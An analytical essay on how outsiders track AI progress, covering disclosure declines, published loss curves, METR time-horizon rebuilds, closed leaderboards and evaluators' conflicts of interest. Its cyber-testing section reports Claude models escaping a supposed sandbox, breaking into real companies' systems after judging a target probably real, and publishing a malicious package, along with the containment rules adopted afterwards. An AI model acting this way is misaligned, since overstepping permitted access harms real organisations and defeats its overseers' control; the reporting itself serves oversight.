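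A changing lead distorts a trend more than a constant one, which does little harm because public models still follow the same path as internal ones, only later. Suppose internal horizons double every 3.6 months while the lead grows from two months to six over a year. Public models then show only eight months of progress in twelve, and their horizon appears to double every 5.4 months. Outsiders would see a slowdown only because developers had waited longer to release their models. If the lead instead shrank from six months to two, the horizon would appear to double every 2.7 months, and outsiders would see an acceleration that had not happened.

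### The pause in cyber testing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but there was a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

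In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It broke into the real company's systems, reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and continued after identifying the target as probably real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it before the package disappeared about an hour later. An internal research model compromised a third organisation but stopped when it identified the target as unrelated to the exercise.

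Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, an article by the privacy software company Captain Compliance, summarises Anthropic's 31 August account of what happened next. Internal cyber tests stopped only briefly. External tests of unreleased models had resumed by the end of August, but some higher-risk work remained on hold.

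A pause of about a month need not damage a long series. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow by about 21% in a month, far less than the uncertainty in any single estimate. Testers can also fill the gap later if they still have access to the same models. The timing of a pause matters more than its length. Outside testing resumed about three weeks before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September. If the company had released a model in mid-August, outsiders could not have tested its hacking ability beforehand.

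Testing conditions also changed. When outside evaluators run cyber tests on unreleased models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic now expects them to use isolated environments, normally with no internet connection. Before a large evaluation, they should let the model try to escape under close supervision. Every prompt should list what the model may and may not attack. Anthropic also recommends telling a model that it *should not* use the internet, rather than that it has no internet, because a prohibition still holds if the model discovers a connection.

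These rules are sensible, but they could affect the scores. A model with precise instructions may waste less time on the wrong target, or may not try methods it would have tried before. Evaluators must also monitor the model throughout and end a run if it leaves the permitted area. They must then decide whether that run counts as a failure, much as METR has to decide how to treat cheating. A tracker could measure the effect of the new rules by running a few older models under both sets of conditions, as METR did when it changed software.

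The new rules also add to the work of testing. Anthropic recommends substantial checks of the environment before programmes of hundreds or thousands of runs. A large government institute can take on that work more easily than a small nonprofit, so fewer organisations may be able to run such tests even though Anthropic has lifted the pause.

### Fewer stated facts, more estimates

Epoch's compute series depends on disclosure rather than access, and developers of leading American models have largely stopped disclosing the most useful fact, training compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that recent US models lack directly reported training compute, so it can't fully substantiate its comparison of American and Chinese models. The recent American figures on that chart must therefore be estimates, and the chart omits any model for which Epoch has too little information to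 make an estimate.

Other disclosures have declined too. According to a version of the Index that uses Epoch's data from 12 February, developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for 4. In 2020, the numbers of models with withheld and open-source training code were about equal.

The consequences are clearest where outsiders can't make good estimates. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that unreported counts have probably kept rising. On the Index's chart of training data, the newest labelled models are Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.6 and Olmo 3, from Alibaba, Z.ai and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The newest labelled OpenAI model is GPT-4, from March 2023. The chart still has recent points, but they come increasingly from developers that publish details.

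Data on training compute has held up better because Epoch can estimate it, but the estimates are less useful for short-term changes. Suppose the compute used to train leading models grows fourfold a year. An error by a factor of 3, the limit for Epoch's "confident" grade, equals about nine and a half months of growth. An error by a factor of 30, the limit for "speculative", equals about two and a half years. Estimates with errors of that size can still show a long trend if the errors are independent. But if Epoch estimates several models using the same wrong assumption about a company's chips, the errors won't cancel out.

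Epoch's last resort, inferring compute from benchmark scores, also causes a problem for researchers who use the compute series to find out how much of the improvement in AI comes from larger training runs. Their reasoning is circular for any model whose compute Epoch inferred this way. If the model does well because of a better training method, the estimate will overstate its compute.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how openly major AI companies describe their models' data, compute, capabilities, risks and usage policies. Its average score also fell, from 58 points to 40 in a year, and companies often disclosed the least about the most capable models, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026). The average can change if the index covers different companies or uses harder questions, so the 18-point fall is only a rough measure of how much information outsiders have lost.

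Some missing information turns up later, and a tracker that works from documents can then correct its record for past years. Using the February data, the AI Index counted 50 American, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean notable models for 2025. With Epoch's data from ten weeks later, the totals were 59, 35 and 8.

### What OpenAI's loss data made possible

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of *pretraining loss* in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers rarely share this kind of information. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, *perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the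 model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he thought the need for shared safety standards was more important. He wanted developers to compare models by perplexity and to use it when setting common limits on how fast AI advances.

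Two days later, outsiders used the data in a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They had the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the losses and estimated from the data where the lines met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to these lines, loss fell further in the nine months to November than in the previous three years.

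Nobody outside OpenAI could have made this calculation a week earlier. The public capability indexes show no comparable break in 2026, so outsiders would not have known about the discrepancy without OpenAI's data. According to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in a short research note of 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output. That might explain why the loss data departed from its trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index did not. METR called the idea a hypothesis and said the note was less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

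Another, less dramatic explanation for the break is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up, as the forum writer gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research arriving at once. If gw is right, outsiders shouldn't expect loss to keep falling at the new rate. gw did not claim to have proved this, but thought METR should have included it as the default explanation. That criticism seems fair, since one company's recovery from a delay could produce the same pair of lines as a general acceleration.

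Technical problems add to the uncertainty. OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text is small. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raised the possibility that the figures don't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubted this.

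Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In METR's January results, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2. Anyone tracking only loss would have missed most of the progress of those years.

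On 4 December, Anthropic followed OpenAI's example by publishing its own loss curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and regards loss as an excellent research tool, but sees several drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that developers could respond to a limit on pretraining by relying more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

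Two large developers have now published histories that outsiders could not have reconstructed. Readers can follow each company's curve over time, but the levels are hard to compare between companies because the test texts differ and the models divide text differently. Extending these histories also depends entirely on the developers. OpenAI keeps its test text private and gives customers the finished product instead of the pretrained model, so only OpenAI can extend its curve.

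### Models that nobody can test again

A tracker can't run a revised test on a model that the developer has withdrawn, which is one reason METR re-estimated fewer than half of its models in the January rebuild. It nearly lost two more, GPT-4-32k-0314 (a version of GPT-4) and o1-preview, but ran them on the new tasks before OpenAI retired them. METR had to use its old testing software for those runs because it hadn't yet moved to its new software.

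These two results are probably sound. METR ran three other models on the new tasks with both sets of software and got very similar horizons: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. METR could make this check only because those three models were still available.

METR couldn't apply a single conversion factor to the old results of the models it did not re-test, because the rebuild lowered its GPT-4 estimates and raised GPT-5's. Estimates for models of similar strength changed more consistently, with Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5 rising by 18%, 29% and 55%. On that basis, Grok 4, which scored 109 minutes on the old tasks, might have scored roughly 130 to 170 minutes on the new ones. That range is still wide for a series whose points are often only a few weeks apart.

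The smaller set of models also affects how confidently METR can describe the trend. The old series included 17 models that had set a new record when they appeared, and the new one has 11. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The two estimates use partly different sets of models, so some of the difference could come from which models METR re-tested.

Withdrawal mainly affects models that run only on their developers' computers, because anyone with a copy of a model's published weights can test it years later. In the AI Index's February data, 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were available through an API, the most common form of release. Unless their developers keep another version open, outsiders will be unable to re-test nearly half of that year's notable models once the companies switch them off. Keeping an old model available costs money and brings in little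 revenue, so a developer may withdraw it without wanting to hide anything.

### Why the missing results are not a random sample

Losing models from a series by chance would usually do little damage. If a tracker follows the best of 20 new models and loses one at random, the chance that it loses the best one is 1 in 20. But if the developer of the best model withholds it because it is so capable, the tracker always loses it.

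When a developer withholds a model, the direction of the error in data on public models depends on the developer's reason. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and when models are withheld for that reason, data on public models understates what the best existing models can do. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. Leaving it out would have made a series on how often public models deceive their users more reassuring, even though OpenAI had built and tested it. Testing pauses can have a similar effect, since the models that break out of a test environment are the ones outsiders most need to know about.

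Developers also select which facts become public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic's stated reason was the risk of helping other developers. This is plausible, because evidence about how fast AI improves is likely to help competitors improve theirs. Protecting commercial secrets will therefore tend to remove the facts that trackers of AI progress value most, even if the developer has no interest in changing the conclusions.

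The same applies to information that developers volunteer. Outsiders learned something real when OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss data, but the companies had a reason to publish it then, because they were arguing for shared limits on AI development and the figures were relevant to that argument.

Trackers cause some gaps themselves. METR skips releases when it lacks the staff to test them, and it prioritises evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI. These gaps aren't random either, but METR usually chooses what to test before it knows the result, whereas a developer has normally tested a model before deciding whether to release it.

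Readers can't correct for missing results by averaging the ones on either side, because the missing ones may differ from both. They can account for the gap better if they know what is missing and why. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe even in general terms, because an accurate description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

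## What happened to trackers that lost their money, host or maintainers?

Several public trackers of AI progress have closed since 2017. Most of their old results survived because other people were free to copy them. Finding another source of new results was harder, and the gaps lasted about a year or longer.

### The EFF's early tracker

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, launched a tracker because it couldn't find a good single place to look up the state of AI. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI raised legal, political and technical safety issues that it should start working on. The tracker, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), collected the best published scores on image recognition, translation, Atari games and many other tasks. It drew on eight earlier collections, including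 one by Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who is now on the AI Index's steering committee.

The EFF's tracker had money from Open Philanthropy but hardly any staff. *AI metrics*, by Eckersley and Nasser, tells volunteers that datasets were missing because there were "a tiny number of us". The two hoped a coalition of organisations would turn the tracker into a self-sustaining community effort. That never happened, and the updates stopped within the year. The EFF doesn't say why. It has kept the page online with a clear warning that the figures are old.

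Papers with Code, a website launched in 2018, soon wrote software to import the EFF's results along with several similar collections. One was a volunteer list of results in language processing, which its founder had kept "as simple as possible" so that others could help maintain it, according to *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing*. The import was easy because the EFF had published all its data in a standard format. The licence, which *sota extractor* records, let anyone reuse the data with credit and on the same terms. ecosyste.ms' *The SOTA extractor pipeline* dates the import software to 7 December 2018, so the gap before the data was reused was probably about a year.

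Eckersley and Nasser also recorded which of their dates might be wrong. For roughly the first 100 results, they hadn't carefully checked which version of a paper first reported each one. After that, they marked a result as checked by citing the exact version of the paper. A successor could therefore see which dates to recheck, which matters for a series meant to show how fast AI is improving.

### Papers with Code

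Papers with Code linked research papers to their code and kept tables of the best results on each task. Anyone could add a result. It joined Facebook's AI division in December 2019, according to Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020). López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) recall in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* that users were told at the time that it would remain a "neutral, open and free resource".

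Coursera reports that the service remained free for about five and a half years and then shut down in July 2025. López-Moreno and colleagues conclude that even a popular service with a rich owner can disappear when maintaining it no longer fits the owner's priorities. They also write that the closure destroyed information that nobody can fully recover, including old results tables and links to code that third parties had contributed.

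A researcher who wants the history of a benchmark can still find much of it in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which has about 2,250 rows of evaluation tables and 300,000 rows linking papers to code. The files date from the end of July, around the time Papers with Code closed, and may be missing some contributions. The larger loss was the website itself, where thousands of people knew to look for results and add their own.

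Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, said it would carry on the work. Papers with Code accepted results from anywhere, but Hugging Face requires a model to be publicly available on its own site and to work with the testing software it supports. Most of the leading American models don't meet the first condition because their developers keep the weights private. A series that joined the old tables to the new ones would therefore switch from the best result by any model to the best result by an open one, and progress might appear to stall at the join.

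A closer replacement appeared in June 2026, after a gap of about eleven months. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face and posts as nielz_r, describes having AI agents read papers and build the leaderboards. He was checking the results himself and had so far covered only prominent papers. AI agents have reduced the work of compiling published results since 2017, when the EFF's volunteers entered many of them by hand. But if one person does all the checking, the new site could end much as the EFF's did.

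### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face has also closed a large tracker of its own. Its researchers started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, after finding it nearly impossible to reproduce the published scores of several language models. They gave every model the same questions in the same order. By the end they had tested more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*.

Hugging Face ran the tests on whatever computing its science team wasn't using. This kept costs down, but capacity was limited, and users sometimes submitted many versions of a model at once. In June 2024 the company began letting users vote on which models it should test first.

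It changed the tests at the same time. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explained that the old benchmarks had become too easy and contained errors, and that some models had probably trained on the questions or on very similar ones. The company replaced the whole set with six harder benchmarks. It also adjusted the scores so that random guessing earned nothing:

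adjusted score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

Scores below chance count as zero. In Hugging Face's example, model A scores 0 on a test with free answers and 52 on a test with two choices per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw averages, by 26 to 25. After the adjustment, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0, so B leads by 5 to 2. The new formula could therefore reverse a ranking even without new questions. Hugging Face archived the old results and tested some well-known models on the new benchmarks, so readers could compare the two versions.

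The second version lasted less than nine months. Hugging Face stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025 because the benchmarks did not test the reasoning and agentic skills in which models were improving, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). A day later a Hugging Face employee, burtenshaw, recommended several leaderboards maintained by other groups for chatbots, vision models, agents and reward models (which score other models' answers during training). The employee thought sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model.

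One user replied angrily that developers of small open models no longer had a trustworthy way to compare their work with everyone else's. The complaint was reasonable, because none of the recommended leaderboards ran thousands of open models through the old tests, though they may have been better guides to the best models. The Allen Institute for AI, which maintained the recommended leaderboard for reward models, also announced on a separate site, Ai2's *Leaderboards*, that the site would stop accepting results in mid-May 2025. It planned to keep the old results available.

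Researchers still use the Open LLM Leaderboard's data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) included the leaderboard in an analysis of whether benchmarks give models any credit for answering "I don't know". *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used results from both versions and identified the exact files it used. Such a study is easy to repeat because the numbers no longer change, but they can't show how good open models have become since March 2025.

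Hugging Face might have gained little by continuing the old tests, since they no longer separated strong models from weak ones. It had switched to harder tests in 2024, much as METR did in 2026, but in 2025 it decided against switching again.

### When a measuring tool closes

At the end of 2026, Google will shut down Perspective API, a tool that researchers have used in many separate series. The tool comes from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and has been free since 2017. It scores text for "toxicity", meaning roughly how rude or disrespectful the text is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Some had used it to follow online abuse, and others to test how often language models write offensive text.

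The group preserved what it could by publishing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can still study those scores, but they won't be able to get comparable scores for new text. A series tracking the toxicity of new language models would have to switch to a different tool, and after December nobody will be able to run both tools on the same new text to compare them.

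Such comparisons have mattered because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions or publishing a full record of changes. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. Anyone comparing an old score with a new one could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the language models.

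Hartmann and colleagues think researchers could have built a replacement that they controlled, but that their field gives too little credit for maintaining shared tools. The lack of a replacement may also be partly because Perspective was free, so few people had a reason to pay for an alternative.

### The FTX collapse

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Future Fund, run by FTX's charitable foundation, collapsed with it. The fund had quickly become a large donor to work on AI risk. Some organisations lost money they had been promised, and those that had already received their grants had to decide whether to keep money that might belong to FTX's customers.

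The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became METR, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if the law let ARC keep it. It set the money aside, and by 2024 it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative expenses.

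ARC called this a particularly straightforward decision because it hadn't spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It didn't name them, but Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to ARC of the same size, $1.25 million over two years for general support. Open Philanthropy dates the grant to November 2022, the month of the bankruptcy, and also lists an earlier grant to ARC of $265,000. The matching amounts may be a coincidence, but they suggest that Open Philanthropy replaced the FTX money.

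The evaluations team doesn't seem to have lost much time. METR's list of model evaluations begins in March 2023, four months after the bankruptcy. The team had not yet started its time-horizon series, so the episode is better evidence of whether an organisation can survive than of whether its data can continue uninterrupted. If ARC had already spent the grant and had no other donor, the team might not have lasted long enough to start the series.

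Stanford, which hosts the AI Index, also agreed to return its gifts from FTX. Fortune (2023) reported that the gifts were largely for pandemic prevention and research, and totalled about $5.5 million according to a lawsuit. A university of Stanford's size can repay that much without closing a programme, but the same sum would have been two-thirds of METR's spending in 2024.

### Two handovers that worked

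METR's separation from ARC in December 2023 caused no visible break in its work. Beth Barnes and her team kept working on evaluations under a new name, so they didn't have to teach their methods to new people. The team's old web address at ARC has shown more recent METR work, such as *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, so readers with an old link could still find the team.

The AI Index's new lead editor, Sha Sajadieh, released the 2026 edition in April. The previous editor, Nestor Maslej, is one of its authors, so Sajadieh could ask him about earlier decisions. Stanford HAI gave science and medicine their own chapters for the first time and kept the report's main sections on research, technical performance and the economy.

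Both handovers happened while the organisation had money and the people handing over were still available, but those who took over the EFF's data had to work from its files and notes.

### What made the difference?

The cases compare as follows:

| Tracker or tool | What went wrong or changed | What remained usable | Who continued the work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF's progress tracker | Updates stopped in 2017 | Results, code and notes | Papers with Code | Probably about a year |
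| Papers with Code | Closed under Meta in 2025 | A copy of the data | Hugging Face staff, in part | About eleven months |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Hugging Face retired it in 2025 | All published results | Nobody on the same tests, as far as is known | Almost 21 months so far |
| Perspective API | Google closes it at the end of 2026 | Scores for 5.9 million texts | No equivalent tool | Begins in 2027 |
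| ARC's evaluations team | ARC gave up its FTX grant | Not affected | The same team, later as METR | None known |
| AI Index | New lead editor for 2026 | Not affected | Sajadieh, with Maslej's help | None |

Open data had the clearest effect. It let Papers with Code reuse the EFF's work, and let Hugging Face staff save Papers with Code's, without having to negotiate with a host that had lost interest. But it preserved only existing results, and someone still had to be willing to produce new ones.

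Documenting a tracker's method makes it easier to restart but doesn't give anyone a reason to do so. The Open LLM Leaderboard used open testing software, and Hugging Face had fixed the version so that others could reproduce its results. It was probably the easiest of the closed trackers to restart, yet it has had the longest gap. Testing thousands of models takes a lot of computing, and a group with that much computing available would probably prefer to run newer benchmarks.

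ARC seems to have survived because it had a second funder, but more money might not have saved the others. Meta and Google could easily have afforded to continue, and Hugging Face ended its leaderboard because it thought the tests were out of date. The EFF's project probably needed people more than another small grant. A tracker can therefore fail even if its host is rich, which is one reason not to assume that a large company or university will keep it running.

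These cases are too few to show how often a closed tracker leaves usable data. Four of them, counting the Allen Institute's site, kept their old results public or had them copied. Even if the true chance of that were only 47%, it would still happen in four cases out of four about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, but Papers with Code inherited the EFF's data, and Hugging Face appears in two of the four. Trackers that vanished along with their data are harder to find, so closed trackers probably leave usable data less often than these cases suggest.

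The trackers that shut down also differ from today's main ones. Epoch's open database is fairly similar to Papers with Code, but METR's private tasks would make its time horizon harder for another organisation to take over. None of the trackers that shut down depended on testing unreleased models, so their history doesn't show whether a developer would give METR's successor the access it had given METR.

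## Do donors and developers influence what trackers report?

Trackers need funding, and often a developer's permission to test a model. Funders and developers may both prefer some results to others. An evaluator has a *conflict of interest* if it has a reason, such as a fee or a friendship, to want a particular result, and its results show *bias* if they actually lean that way. Much of the criticism of trackers in 2026 establishes a conflict of interest but only implies bias.

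Medicine has thousands of studies, so researchers can measure how results vary with funding. A Cochrane review of drug and device research found that manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results about a quarter more often than other studies. Nobody can make this comparison for AI trackers yet, because few organisations make comparable measurements and nearly all of them have some tie to the industry. The evidence comes from individual cases where a tracker had an awkward result to report.

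The question drew more attention in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original problems that could take specialists hours or days, without mentioning that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the FrontierMath paper the same day.

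A month later, a contractor on the project complained publicly that Epoch had not told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch then said that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but about 50 of them. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

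OpenAI could therefore study questions that its competitors had never seen, and the mathematicians had lost the chance to refuse to work for it. Epoch kept back the 50 solutions as a check. If OpenAI trained on the answers it had, its models should do worse on the problems whose answers it lacked. But a model's scores on the two groups will also differ by chance. If its true success rate is p on both, and the groups contain n₁ and n₂ problems, the standard error of the difference is

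√(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

If a model solves 25% of the problems, the standard error of the difference between its scores on groups of 50 and 250 problems is about 6.7 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points. Comparing the two scores would catch a model that had memorised most of the answers, but a single test would probably miss an advantage of five points.

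In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, well below the figure its client, OpenAI, had announced. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI may have let the model use more computing and Epoch used a newer, larger set of problems. Still, Epoch's publication of the lower score is evidence that OpenAI hadn't bought favourable results, and the known harm came from the secrecy about their arrangement.

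Epoch AI now pledges to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, and when choosing partners it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It has also worked for OpenAI's competitors, testing models for Google DeepMind and xAI and running a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic. A tracker with several rival clients has less reason to favour any one of them. OpenAI returned in 2026 for an audit of FrontierMath's data. Correcting errors in a benchmark can change every developer's score, so readers will want to know who decides on each correction.

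### Who should pay an evaluator?

OpenAI paid Epoch to build a test. A developer that pays someone to judge its own models creates a more direct conflict.

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. They will attack its newest models to find weaknesses, assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it wrote in the announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet.

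Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic, with the largest deployment of its programming agent, Claude Code. On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) allows fees as long as they don't depend on the findings. But under its terms an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and Accenture appears to fail that condition.

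Anthropic defines independent evaluators as those that hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does better by this standard than a small nonprofit would, because of its size. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. That annual amount is about 24 times what METR spent in 2024, so a small nonprofit that accepted even a tenth of it would depend heavily on Anthropic. But Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, and a finding that Anthropic's models are unsafe could hurt that business regardless of who paid for the evaluation.

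Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluation should develop like larger, established industries, and that clients should pay evaluators a fair market price until a better mechanism exists. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome and refuses work that would misrepresent its research. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluations.

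METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that the organisation prioritised independence and trustworthiness and had never accepted payment from leading AI developers for running evaluations.

Apollo's rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a good verdict, but the developer can still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. METR avoids this problem with fees but has a similar one with free tokens, which a developer could stop providing. SE Gyges, who writes the newsletter Very Sane AI, raises this problem in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and argues that tokens have cash value because they are the main product these companies sell.

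METR doesn't publish the value of its tokens, but METR (2026) reported a theft of $600,000 in credits, which gives some idea of the scale. That equals 7% of METR's spending in 2024, and an organisation that can overlook that much use presumably uses a great deal itself. Gyges is right that the tokens are a financial tie, but they are a weaker tie than a fee that pays salaries.

Charging fees and refusing them are both defensible if readers know the terms. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary in which evaluators would report how the developer selected them, their pay and incentives, and any conflicts of interest. In such a summary, METR could report the value of its tokens and Apollo could report its fee.

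### The need to be invited back

If a developer stops letting METR see its internal models, METR cannot get access to them from anyone else, whereas an evaluator that loses a client can look for another.

METR wrote in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It let companies leave the exercise silently and set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. A reader commented below the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

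Careful researchers leave out weak and irrelevant claims anyway, but doing so would bias METR's work if it left out only unflattering ones. If METR had ten weak claims in a company's favour and ten against, and dropped half of those against, readers would see twice as many favourable claims as unfavourable ones, even if every remaining claim were true. METR doesn't say how it treated weak claims that flattered a company. Its admission is the most direct evidence that the need for access has influenced a tracker's published work, although METR describes an influence on the process and details and denies any effect on its conclusions.

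Five months later, METR staff publicly criticised one of the four companies. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

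Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all their conclusions. They published on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access to its offices and internal tools. METR had valuable access to lose, so the review is good evidence that access had not silenced it.

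A company veto makes it hard to judge an evaluator by its published work, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed. Anthropic is not known to have blocked a METR review, but the public might never have heard if it had. METR's later agreement with Anthropic removed the veto, which makes METR's published findings easier to interpret.

METR's findings of 5 November were also unwelcome to Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the company's doubled pace of development with its chief executive's calls for a slowdown. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Readers would therefore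 have had good reason to examine it themselves.

Some critics suspect METR of exaggerating instead. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR called for deep access to companies' systems. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* describes this call as a way for evaluators to create a permanent role for themselves, by presenting an old problem as new and invisible from outside. METR would get more work if people accepted its case for access. But it could have caused much more alarm in the same report by stressing its highest estimates of Sol's time horizon, and it chose not to rely on any of them.

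### Investors among the donors

Joe Bak-Coleman, who also writes about academic research and its funding, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. One example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Hedley used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a similar arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

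Gyges applies this argument to METR and Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

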